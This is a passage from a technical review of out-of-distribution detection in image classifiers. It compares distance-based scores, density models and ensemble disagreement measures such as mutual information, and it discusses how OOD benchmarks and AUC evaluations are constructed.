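Their remedy is to scale every feature vector to length 1 before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. This cut SwinV2-B's miss rate on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. They also tested the same network on 17 sets of simple synthetic images. The original score missed at least 10% of the images in ten of these sets, while the scaled score missed less than 10% in every set. Scaling lowered the average miss rate for 41 of 44 ImageNet networks.

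Relative Mahalanobis distance fits one more normal distribution to all the training features, ignoring class, and subtracts the distance to that distribution from the usual score. Suppose two equally common classes are centred on (−4, 0) and (4, 0), each with a variance of 1 in both directions. The overall distribution then has a variance of 17 in the first direction and 1 in the second. The points (0, 0) and (0, 3) have usual scores of 16 and 25, but both have a relative score of 16. The second feature doesn't help to separate the classes, so its contribution cancels. This removes irrelevant variation, but it also hides OOD inputs that are unusual only in such a direction.

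ViM (virtual-logit matching) scores an input using both its features and its logits. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most and measures how much of a new input's feature vector lies outside them. *MahaVar* (2026) describes how ViM converts the length of this leftover part into a logit for an imaginary OOD class, then applies softmax to it together with the real logits. ViM treats an input as more likely to be OOD when the leftover part is large compared with the evidence for the real classes.

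### Memory and time

The kNN score needs far more storage than the Mahalanobis score. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per image, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. At four bytes per number, storing all of these features for kNN takes about 10.5 gigabytes. The 1,000 class means and the covariance matrix for the Mahalanobis score take about 25 megabytes.

Comparing a new image with every stored vector takes about 2.6 billion multiplications, more than half of what the network uses to process the image. Approximate search can reduce this number. The Mahalanobis score takes only about 6 million multiplications if the class means are transformed in advance so that the covariance becomes the identity matrix.

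Papers differ on how much computation the kNN and Mahalanobis scores require. *COMBOOD* (2026) describes kNN as more accurate and more efficient than Mahalanobis, while Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Softmax*, describe both as a heavy burden at test time. Part of the difference may arise because the 2018 version of the Mahalanobis score used features from several layers. Computation is hardly an issue with small training sets. Raina and Schmah used at most 5,000 training images and report inference times of 0.002 to 0.03 seconds for all their single-network scores.

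### Feature collapse

Distance scores fail when different inputs receive the same features, a problem known as feature collapse. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on photographs of dogs. The network classified the three training categories with 95% accuracy, but its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and their features overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUC of only 0.537.

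Some training methods try to prevent collapse by keeping feature distances in line with input distances. Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, state the usual requirement for any two inputs:

L₁‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂‖x₁ − x₂‖

Here L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The upper limit stops a small change in the input from causing a large change in the features, and the lower limit stops two different inputs from sharing the same features.

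Spectral normalisation is a common way to impose these limits. It divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. This controls the upper limit but not the lower one, since a layer can still flatten some directions completely. The lower limit comes from residual layers, which add a computed change g(v) to their input v. If g(v) differs between two inputs by at most c times the distance between them, with c below 1, the layer's outputs are at least 1 − c times that distance apart. Zhang and colleagues object that this ties the method to networks with residual layers. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) proposes appending the raw input to the features instead, so that the distance between two combined vectors is never smaller than the distance between their inputs.

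These guarantees are less useful for images, because the input distance is usually measured in pixels. A photograph of a dog may be no further in pixel distance from a photograph of a cat than another cat photograph is, so preserving that distance does little to help detect the dog. In a test on small photographs, *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) added spectral normalisation and residual connections to a network. For detecting images of house numbers, the AUC of one score based on disagreement among several final layers rose from 0.544 to 0.628. A score computed from the features without class labels stayed below 0.5 on the same images.

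### Putting distance into the output

Other methods build distance into the classifier's probabilities. In *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers*, Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020) examined logits of the form zₖ = −‖h(x) − wₖ‖, where wₖ is a learned centre for class k. Such a logit falls as the input moves away from the class, but softmax cancels the effect because it depends only on differences between logits. For example, if two centres lie at −1 and 1 on a line, an input at 5 is 6 and 4 away from them, so the softmax confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.88. For an input at 100, the distances are 101 and 99, and the confidence is still 0.88.

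Their alternative gives each class its own yes-or-no probability of 2/(1 + exp(d)), where d is the input's distance from the class's centre. This equals 1 at the centre and approaches 0 far away. In the same example, the larger probability is about 0.04 for the input at 5 and practically zero at 100. The method made confidence match accuracy more closely on corrupted photographs, but its detection AUCs were poor because misclassified ID images and OOD images both received low confidence. It was also difficult to train on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

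Bui and Liu's Density-Softmax instead fits a density model, p(h), to the features, so that p(h) is higher where training features are more common. The method scales p(h) to lie between 0 and 1, then multiplies every logit by it before applying softmax. For the cat-dog network with logits of 4 and 1, the softmax confidence stays at 0.95 when the density is 1. When the density is 0.1, the logits shrink to 0.4 and 0.1 and the confidence drops to 0.57. The method needs only one pass through the network, but it still depends on the features. If the network gives a dog the same features as a cat, the dog will also get the same density.

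### What the features contain

A distance score may detect OOD inputs poorly because the features lack the necessary information or because the distance is computed in a way that doesn't capture it. Li, Lu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using two ResNets and two vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches. All four were trained on ImageNet, and the OOD images came from ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist.

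For each combination, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, to distinguish ID from OOD images by their features, and tested it on held-out images. A real detector has no such OOD examples to learn from, so the oracle's AUC estimates how well any feature-based score could do. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate ID images from the more difficult OOD sets.

The oracle's shortfall from a perfect AUC is good evidence that ID and OOD features overlap, but Li, Lu and colleagues go a little too far in calling it "irreducible". A linear classifier divides the feature space with a flat boundary, so it can fail on a group of OOD inputs surrounded by ID classes, while a distance score might still detect them.

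They also tested whether irrelevant features were making the Mahalanobis score worse. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most, to the ID and OOD features together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the score its highest AUC. This raised the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the ViTs, it closed nearly all of the gap that better scoring could close between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

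Irrelevant directions add variation to the distance, which can hide even a large shift in a relevant direction. If ID features are normally distributed, the squared Mahalanobis distance to an input's own class mean averages 512 when there are 512 directions, with a standard deviation of 32. An OOD input shifted by four standard deviations in one direction adds an average of 16 to that squared distance, which is half its standard deviation. With 32 directions, the squared distance has a standard deviation of 8, so the same shift adds twice the standard deviation and is much easier to detect.

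The right directions depend on which OOD inputs have to be detected. For one ViT, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those images but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist much worse. Someone who doesn't know which OOD inputs will arrive therefore can't choose the right directions in advance.

Methods that use only ID data recover part of the benefit. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) applied PCA to training features alone, which improved the Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNets. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM also estimate the relevant directions from ID data. In Li, Lu and colleagues' test on ImageNet-OOD, both helped with ResNets but brought little or no improvement with ViTs.

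The overlap shrank slowly as networks grew. With ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the largest model tested, the oracle still fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUC on ImageNet-OOD. All six practical scores, including relative Mahalanobis and ViM, did worse than the oracle.

### Why a density model does not settle the matter

If distance in a classifier's features is unreliable, an obvious alternative is to model the probability density of the training inputs, p(x), and flag inputs where it is low. But detection requires the probability that an input is OOD given what it looks like, p(OOD | x). By Bayes' rule, ranking inputs by that probability is the same as ranking them by the ratio

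p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID).

A model of the training data estimates only the denominator of the ratio between an input's density among OOD inputs and its density among ID data. An input that is rare among ID data can be even rarer among the OOD inputs that actually occur.

Li, Lu and colleagues give an example in which ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, while OOD values have mean 2 and the same variance. A density model with the correct mean of 0 gives large negative values high OOD scores, although they are almost certainly ID, and its detection AUC is about 0.86. Moving the model's mean far below zero makes it fit the ID data very badly, but larger values then consistently get higher OOD scores, and the AUC rises to 0.92.

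Density also depends on how the data is expressed. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, every value has the same density, but the density of x² is highest near zero. Squaring x therefore changes how the inputs rank, even though it loses no information. The ratio above does not have this problem, because such a change scales its numerator and denominator equally.

The level of detail a model learns also affects how well it detects out-of-distribution inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns the frequency of each breed could score every dog as 100 times more anomalous than every cat, but this difference doesn't help it detect out-of-distribution images such as aeroplanes.

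Their experiments show the same conflict in real models. The Mahalanobis score corresponds to a density model with one normal distribution per class. When they gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix, the model fitted ImageNet features less well but detected ImageNet-OOD better at every step. They also used the training loss of a diffusion transformer, an image generator, as an uncertainty score. This score detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on Textures, whose images the transformer could often reconstruct accurately from noisy copies despite never having trained on them.

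### When distance beats the outputs

Müller and Hein provide the broadest recent evidence in favour of distance. They report average miss rates for 44 networks trained on ImageNet and eight trained on CIFAR-100, with several OOD datasets for each.

| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% | 62.1% |
| Maximum logit | 49.0% | 55.9% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 48.9% | 50.9% |
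| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 52.5% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 51.3% |
| Mahalanobis with scaled features | 34.9% | 44.1% |

The results behind these averages vary widely between networks. On one ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method, which pulls images of the same class together, the ordinary Mahalanobis score missed 95.5% of OOD images, about the same as a random score. Softmax confidence missed 54.0%, and Mahalanobis with scaled features missed 44.5%.

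On CIFAR-10, distance scores have less of an advantage. *RankOOD* (2025) reports that the ordinary Mahalanobis score missed 49.9% of OOD images from similar datasets and 32.2% from more distant ones, compared with 48.2% and 31.7% for softmax confidence. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs. In *DAVIS* (2026), kNN had an AUC of 0.942 on a ReLU network, compared with 0.912 for softmax confidence and 0.941 for energy. When ReLU was replaced with GELU, a smoother function, energy had an AUC of 0.960 and kNN 0.951.

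According to *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), distance scores are good at detecting inputs far from the ID classes but weak on inputs close to them. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found a similar pattern on convolutional networks, using a measure based on retention curves and comparing OOD images only with correctly classified ID images. Energy and the maximum logit performed best when the OOD data was similar to the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the difference grew. On pretrained ViTs adapted to the task, the best-performing scores more often measured what remains after projecting the features onto the main directions of the training data, as ViM does.

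Raina and Schmah compared kNN with softmax entropy for small training sets, but they measured the distance between logits rather than features from earlier layers. The AUCs below are averages over four OOD datasets.

| Training data | kNN | Softmax entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 handwritten digits | 0.860 | 0.468 |
| 1,000 handwritten digits | 0.854 | 0.733 |
| 5,000 handwritten digits | 0.922 | 0.794 |
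| 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, pretrained network | 0.818 | 0.905 |

Distance worked much better than entropy on the digits, where the network was trained from scratch. With 500 digits, kNN reached an AUC of 0.991 on characters from other alphabets, while entropy reached 0.145, meaning that it ranked most of those characters as more familiar than the digits. Entropy did better than kNN on CIFAR-10, but the photographs, network design and pretraining all changed together, so it is unclear which of them caused the reversal. A modified kNN score that also uses how close an input is to each class reached 0.903 on CIFAR-10, almost matching entropy.

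Results from varied photographs may not apply to specialised images. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that both output-based and distance-based scores detect out-of-distribution inputs less well when all the training images come from one domain, such as medical scans or industrial inspection images.

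## Scoring an input by disagreement among models

Output-based and distance-based scores both depend on what one network happened to learn. Many settings of a network's weights can classify the training images equally well, and chance factors, such as the starting weights, determine which of them a training run reaches. Two cat-dog networks trained on the same photographs will give similar answers for photographs like those. But the training photographs don't determine how to classify an aeroplane, so one network may classify it as a cat and the other as a dog. Both may be confident, which would make a score computed from either network alone misleading, but their disagreement suggests that the input is out-of-distribution.

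Scoring by disagreement can detect an unfamiliar input only if the networks' predictions differ on it. If two networks learned to recognise dogs by the same texture, and a photograph of an aeroplane contains that texture, both will predict "dog" and no measure of disagreement will flag the photograph.

### Where the models come from

A deep ensemble is the most direct way to get several models:

1. Train the same network design M times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples.
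2. Pass the new input through all M networks to get M lists of class probabilities.
3. Average the lists to get the ensemble's prediction, and measure how much they differ to get an uncertainty score.

The networks in a deep ensemble are trained on the same data with different random seeds, so their disagreement leaves out the variation that a different sample of training data would cause. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared the two sources of variation by training ensembles on randomly reweighted versions of the data. The random seed accounted for most of the disagreement, so a deep ensemble captures most of the variation.

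Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, and engineers normally disable it after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, passes the same input through the network many times, and treats each pass as a separate model. These models are variations on one solution, whereas separately trained networks often reach quite different solutions. Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) combined the two approaches in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training* by using dropout in each of five separately trained networks.

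A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior, which combines prior assumptions with the evidence from the training data. Drawing weights from the posterior gives as many models as needed. Because a posterior over every weight is expensive to compute, the last-layer Laplace method uses one only for the final layer:

1. Train a network in the usual way and freeze every layer before the last.
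2. Fit a normal distribution to the final layer's weights, centred on their trained values. Make it narrow in directions where a small change would noticeably worsen the fit to the training data, and wide in the others.
3. Compute the new input's features once, draw many sets of final-layer weights, and compute class probabilities with each set.

Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, report that drawing 1,000 sets of logits adds about 7% to the time a ResNet-50 takes to process an image. A deep ensemble of five networks takes five times as long as one network. However, sampling only the final layer does not prevent feature collapse, because every sampled layer receives the same features.

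### Splitting the entropy

Let p₁, …, p_M be the lists of class probabilities from the M models, p̄ their average, and H the entropy. Then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + I.

The left side is the total predictive entropy. The first term on the right, the expected entropy, is high when the individual models are unsure. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the predicted label and the choice of model. It measures how far the models' predictions lie from their average and is zero only when the predictions are identical. Researchers usually treat expected entropy as a measure of data (aleatoric) uncertainty and mutual information as a measure of model (epistemic) uncertainty.

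The table applies the formula to three pairs of two-class models.

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The first two pairs have the same average, (0.5, 0.5), and therefore the same total entropy, log 2 ≈ 0.693. In the first pair, each model has an entropy of −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 ≈ 0.325, which leaves 0.368 for mutual information. In the second pair, each model is as unsure as possible, so its entropy is also log 2 and the mutual information is 0. The first pattern might come from an aeroplane and the second from a blurred photograph that could show either animal. Mutual information distinguishes these cases where total entropy cannot, which should help with ambiguous ID inputs.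 As the third pair shows, an OOD input still gets a low score on every measure if both models confidently give it the same label.

The number of models also limits mutual information, which cannot exceed log M. With five networks and 1,000 classes, the limit is 1.61, whereas total entropy can reach 6.91. *Position* (2026) derives bounds of this kind and argues that they help explain why entropy-based measures are poorly suited to OOD detection. But the limit harms the AUC only when many inputs score close to it, and an input scores that high only if the networks put almost all their probability on separate sets of classes.

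### Mutual information or total entropy

According to Everett and colleagues, Smith and Gal found in 2018 that mutual information was far better than total entropy at detecting OOD inputs. It has shown no consistent advantage in more recent results.

Raina and Schmah tested both on small training sets, drawing 500 networks from the posterior for each score. They compared both with the softmax entropy of a single, conventionally trained network. The AUCs below are averages over four OOD datasets.

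| Training data | One network's entropy | Total entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 handwritten digits | 0.468 | 0.858 | 0.867 |
| 1,000 handwritten digits | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.904 |
| 5,000 handwritten digits | 0.794 | 0.956 | 0.953 |
| 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, pretrained network | 0.905 | 0.912 | 0.687 |

Mutual information was about as good as total entropy on the digits but much worse on the photographs. On Textures, its AUC was 0.564, against 0.969 for total entropy. Raina and Schmah attribute this gap to the prior on the weights, which was a single normal distribution per weight for the photographs and a more flexible mixture for the digits. That is plausible, since mutual information depends entirely on how the sampled networks differ. However, the images, network design and pretraining also changed, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the prior.

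Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, conclude that mutual information is the best measure for OOD detection. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared three measures of disagreement. For a deep ensemble, mutual information had AUCs of 0.860 on CIFAR-100, 0.856 on photographs of places and 0.872 on house numbers. A measure that registers disagreement only when models prefer different labels had AUCs of 0.762, 0.758 and 0.776. It ignores useful information, because if two models assign probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55 to the same class, it registers no disagreement, while their mutual information is 0.12. The tests did not include total entropy, so they show only that mutual information is a good measure of disagreement.

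The choice of score made little difference for slightly corrupted ImageNet photographs. With one last-layer Laplace network, Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig report AUCs of 0.639 for mutual information, 0.635 for total entropy and 0.632 for expected entropy. Expected entropy does not measure disagreement, so disagreement can have added very little here. They computed the three scores with different approximations, which could account for such small differences.

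The best measure may also change when the aim is to set aside likely mistakes. Hofman and colleagues prove that it is best to remove inputs in order of their expected loss, and that total uncertainty is the model's estimate of that loss. When the loss counts errors, this estimate is one minus the softmax confidence of the averaged prediction. Mutual information is less suitable because a blurred photograph can leave every model equally unsure and still lead to a mistake.

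### What several models add to one

In Raina and Schmah's tests, using many networks raised the entropy score's AUC by 0.39 with 500 digits but by only 0.007 on CIFAR-10. The larger gain may not come entirely from disagreement, because with 500 digits the Bayesian network also classified more test images correctly (92.6%, against 84.2% for the conventional network). The gain on CIFAR-10 is closer to the 0.01 to 0.05 that Pearce and colleagues reported in 2021 for specialised methods.

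A deep ensemble may not be necessary. In Hofman and colleagues' tests, a Laplace approximation built around one trained network had mutual-information AUCs of 0.845, 0.863 and 0.865 on the same three OOD datasets, close to the ensemble's and slightly higher on the Places dataset. Monte Carlo dropout was lower on all three, at 0.829, 0.837 and 0.835.

Everett and colleagues showed in 2022 that a detector can have a reasonable overall AUC and still perform poorly at strict thresholds. They scored inputs by mutual information across their five dropout networks and considered only thresholds that flagged at most 1% of ID images. The ordinary ensembles scored little better than chance (0.5) on a version of the AUC restricted to that range, and often missed even images of pure random noise.

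The remedy was to change training images slightly in the direction that most reduced mutual information, then train the networks so that mutual information increased with the size of the change. This raised the restricted AUC to at least 0.75 without OOD examples. The training also lowered classification accuracy by 5% on CIFAR-10, 7% on a 200-class version of ImageNet, and no more than 2% elsewhere.

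### Far from the data

The logits of a ReLU network eventually change linearly as an input moves away from the training data, which is why a single network can become more confident with distance. Ulmer and Cinà, in *Know Your Limits* (2021), prove a related result for several networks. They multiply one value of an input, such as one measurement in a patient's record, by an ever larger number and leave the other values unchanged. Each network eventually stays in a region where its logits have the form Vx + a, for a fixed matrix V and a fixed vector a.

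The theorem requires every network to use ReLU units. It also requires every entry of V in each network's final region to be non-zero, so that each logit depends on each input value. Under these conditions, softmax confidence, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, total entropy and mutual information all converge to fixed values. The result covers deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, since each dropout pass is a ReLU network.

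The fixed value can be high. If one class has the steepest slope in each network, each network ends up predicting a single class with certainty. When all the networks predict the same class, total entropy and mutual information fall to zero, and the ensemble is as overconfident as one network. If five networks instead split three to two, both measures settle at 0.67, near the two-class maximum of 0.69, and the input is easy to flag. The theorem therefore shows that these scores stop changing with distance, but whether detection fails depends on how diverse the networks are.

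Ulmer and Cinà's experiments on two interlocking crescents of points fit this reading. An ordinary ensemble had large open regions of constant uncertainty far from the data, which were less apparent in an ensemble trained to encourage its members to differ. Ulmer and Cinà accept that detection could succeed with diverse networks but argue that it is often unreliable in practice. Like the single-network result, the theorem applies most directly to data without natural limits.

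A Bayesian last layer can limit the overconfidence without removing it. With two classes, suppose the functional margin between them varies across the sampled layers with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average confidence is then approximately

1 / (1 + exp(−μ / √(1 + πσ²/8))).

Far from the data, the features grow roughly in proportion to distance, so μ and σ grow together. With μ = 4 and σ = 2, the confidence is about 0.92. Multiplying both by ten raises it to 0.96, and it barely rises at greater distances. A single network with margins of 4 and 40 would go from 0.98 to almost exactly 1.

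### Whether disagreement vanishes with more data

Li, Lu and colleagues object to any use of model uncertainty for OOD detection. As ID data accumulates, the posterior concentrates on one setting of the weights. With unlimited data, every sampled model would be the same and mutual information would be zero for all inputs, yet OOD inputs would still exist. They conclude that model uncertainty measures something other than whether an input is OOD, and becomes less useful for detection as the training set grows.

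They illustrated this with a last-layer Laplace model that classifies aeroplanes, dogs and trucks using features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. As they added training data, the posterior contracted and detection worsened, approaching the performance of an ordinary final layer with fixed weights.

This outcome is unavoidable for the score they plotted, the softmax confidence of the averaged prediction, and for total entropy. Once the sampled models are nearly identical, their averaged prediction is nearly the same as one model's prediction. Mutual information, however, can shrink for every input and still rank the inputs correctly.

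Jain and Bates prove that mutual information at an input x is approximately C(x)/n when the number of training examples, n, is large. Their theorem assumes that the model can represent the true class probabilities and that the data determines its weights. Suppose C(x) is 20 for OOD inputs and 2 for ID inputs. With 1,000 examples, the scores are 0.02 and 0.002. With 100,000 examples, they fall to 0.0002 and 0.00002, but the AUC stays the same.

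Detection then depends on whether C(x) is larger for OOD inputs. For a two-class final layer with features h(x), Jain and Bates's formula reduces to

C(x) = ½ p(1 − p) · h(x)ᵀ J⁻¹ h(x),

where p is the probability of one class and J is the Fisher information, which measures how much an average training example reveals about the weights. The part after the dot acts like a squared distance, because it is large when the features point in a direction where training examples provide little information. But p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 for an undecided network to 0.001 for one with 99.9% confidence. A dog that the network confidently calls a truck would need a distance term about 250 times as large to get the same score as one it was undecided about. More data does not remove this problem, which gives Li, Lu and colleagues' broader criticism more force than the shrinking posterior does.

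The assumption that data determines the weights holds better for a final layer on fixed features than for a whole network. Even unlimited photographs of cats and dogs would not determine how a flexible network classifies aeroplanes. Training the whole network on more data can also improve its features, which the three-class experiment held fixed. In Raina and Schmah's tests, the AUC of mutual information rose from 0.867 with 500 training digits to 0.953 with 5,000. Its lead over one network's entropy shrank from 0.40 to 0.16, as expected from the objection. These training sets are too small to show what happens with millions of images.

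Disagreement can also shrink as networks grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained ensembles of ten simple networks on handwritten digits and made the networks progressively wider. Mutual information fell for both digits and pictures of clothing, but the AUC for detecting the clothing rose slightly. Kirsch also reports that Fellaji and Pennerath found much worse detection in such ensembles trained on CIFAR-10, so the result does not hold for every dataset.

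In another experiment, Kirsch divided 24 CIFAR-10 networks into groups and measured disagreement between the groups' averaged predictions. Larger groups disagreed less and were slightly worse at detecting house numbers. Part of this decline may be due to noise, because the number of groups fell from 24 to 2 as their size increased, and two predictions give a much noisier measure of disagreement than 24.

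*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) also finds that ensembles can disagree less overall without showing less contrast between ID and OOD inputs. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, its ensembles had lower mutual information than a deep ensemble, but their average was 3.4 times as high for OOD images as for ID images, compared with 3.2 times for the deep ensemble. This ratio does not determine the AUC, which also depends on how much the ID and OOD scores overlap.

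## Building the test and computing the detection AUC

Testing any of these scores requires a set of ID inputs and a set of OOD inputs. The ID inputs should be ones the network did not train on, because networks tend to be more certain about their training images, which would make almost any score look better than it is. The OOD inputs are harder to choose, because a network could receive almost anything and a test can include only a small part of those possibilities.

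### Which OOD inputs to include

An experimenter first has to decide whether covariate-shifted inputs count as OOD. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that in many applications people would rather have a network handle noisy images, or images from another hospital, than flag them. For those applications, such images belong in the ID group or in a separate test of accuracy, because putting them in the OOD group would favour scores that react to a change of camera. They belong in the OOD group if the aim is to detect that change. The plain retina network's detection AUC of 37.6% on Indian photographs is a failure only if the network is meant to detect a change of camera.

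Researchers usually divide semantic shifts into near and far. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, photographs from CIFAR-100 are near-OOD because they show different classes in a similar style, while images of house numbers are far-OOD. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the near case matters in medicine because a diagnostic system may confidently classify a new disease as a known one, with fatal results.

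The boundary between near and far depends on the ID data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists pictures of clothing as near-OOD for a network trained on handwritten digits and far-OOD for one trained on CIFAR-10. The boundary may also depend on the network, so *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2022) sorts unseen classes by how hard they are for each network. Every network is then tested on some difficult inputs, but the test is no longer the same for every network.

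Near and far inputs need separate AUCs. Pooling several OOD datasets gives an AUC equal to the average of their separate AUCs, weighted by the number of images in each dataset. A score with an AUC of 0.98 on 9,000 far images and 0.62 on 1,000 near ones has a pooled AUC of 0.944, which doesn't show how poorly it detects the near ones.

Recent papers differ in how many OOD datasets they use and whether they average the results. For ImageNet networks, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) list miss rates separately for ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. For CIFAR-10 networks, they adapt code from the shared benchmark OpenOOD and test on six datasets: CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, handwritten digits, house numbers, Textures and photographs of places. *RankOOD* (2025) gives one average for OOD datasets similar to CIFAR-10 and another for more distant ones. Müller and Hein (2025) average over several datasets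 and test their synthetic images separately. The 2026 paper on singular value ensembles uses a single pair, comparing CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10.

### Familiar images in the OOD set

Collections of "OOD" photographs sometimes contain objects from the ID classes. Suppose this is true of a share c of the images, and that the score treats them like any other ID images. Pairs that include one of them come out in the right order half the time, so

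measured AUC = (1 − c) × true AUC + c/2.

If c is 0.1 and the true AUC is 0.95, the measured AUC is 0.905. A perfect detector would have a measured AUC of 0.95. The effect on the miss rate is larger. With a threshold that leaves 95% of ID images unflagged, a perfect detector would appear to miss 9.5% of the OOD set.

Removing shared classes is the simplest precaution. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, found nine classes that CIFAR-100 shares with Tiny ImageNet and left them out whenever they tested one dataset against the other. Tests of covariate shift instead require removing the classes that are not shared. Li, Lu and colleagues used photographs from STL-10 to measure how well CIFAR-10 networks perform when the appearance of the images changes, and they dropped the monkey class because CIFAR-10 doesn't have one. Comparing class names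 does not reveal stray objects in the background of a photograph, so finding those requires checking the images by hand, as was done for NINCO.

An OOD class may also have appeared in the network's earlier training data, and this error raises the AUC. This happened when Li, Lu and colleagues tested 54 networks on ImageNet-OOD, because some had first been trained on its source, ImageNet-21K. Among the most accurate networks, these had much higher AUCs than others with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy. For a network trained on images from across the internet, it may be impossible to find out which classes are new.

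### Why one OOD dataset is not enough

OOD detection can be treated as a two-class problem by training a classifier on ID images and a collection of outliers, but the classifier may not detect outliers from other datasets. The classifiers Shafaei and colleagues trained this way were almost perfect on images from the two training datasets. When a third dataset replaced the outliers, average accuracy fell to 68%, where guessing gives 50%, because the classifiers had learned to tell the two training datasets apart.

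Choosing a threshold or another setting on the outliers used for the final test causes a milder form of the same problem. Shafaei and colleagues' procedure, OD-test, prevents it by using three datasets:

1. Train the network on the ID dataset.
2. Choose the threshold and any other settings with held-out ID images and one outlier dataset.
3. Measure accuracy on new ID images and an equal number of images from a different outlier dataset.
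4. Repeat with other combinations of datasets and average the results.

Each method went through 308 such experiments. ODIN, which computes softmax confidence after rescaling the logits and slightly altering the image, was the best on larger images, but its average accuracy stayed below 80%. Distance to the nearest training images in pixel space beat plain softmax confidence on average because it did better on small, simple images. On larger and more varied images, it was close to guessing. These results are from 2018 and the networks are now old, so the accuracies are of historical interest, but the argument for a third dataset does not depend on them.

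An AUC needs no threshold, but most scores have other settings, such as the number of neighbours in kNN, the number of classes LogitGap compares, or the number of directions kept before computing a Mahalanobis distance. Someone who picks the value with the highest AUC on the test set has tuned on the test set. Such a choice can also transfer badly to another dataset, as when the ImageNet-OOD directions made detection of Textures worse.

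### Training on known outliers

Outlier exposure uses outliers openly, during training. For a network with K classes, it minimises

average of −log p_y(x) over ID images + α × average of −(1/K) Σ log pₖ(x′) over outliers.

The first term is the usual training loss, where y is the correct class. The second term, weighted by α, is lowest when the network gives every class a probability of 1/K on an outlier x′.

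Li, Lu and colleagues found that outlier exposure improves detection in most cases but lowers accuracy under covariate shift. They compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one in the standard way and one with outliers from an image collection called TIN-597. They set α to 0.5, trained each version three times and averaged the results. Detection did not improve on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. The covariate-shifted images were pictures of the same classes from two other collections and CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption. Accuracy also fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. A test that measured only the detection AUC would have missed both drops in accuracy.

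Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that a classifier trained to separate ID images from outliers, if training succeeds completely, ranks inputs by p(ID | x), the probability that x is ID rather than one of the training outliers. This ranking has the highest possible AUC when the test outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers, but there is no such guarantee when they come from a different one. If the training outliers are random noise, the ranking is the same as ranking by the density of the ID data, and a network trained to separate photographs from noise learns little about photographs of unfamiliar things.

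With outlier exposure, the softmax confidence of the ideal network is

1/K + p(ID | x) × (m − 1/K),

where m is the largest class probability for x on the assumption that it is ID. The confidence therefore mixes the input's origin with uncertainty about its label. Take ten classes. An input with a 90% chance of being ID and two equally likely labels has m = 0.5 and a confidence of 0.46. An input with only a 50% chance of being ID but an obvious label has m = 1 and a confidence of 0.55, so it looks more familiar. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained several methods of this family in exactly the same way, they performed similarly, which suggests that the choice of outliers matters more than the exact loss.

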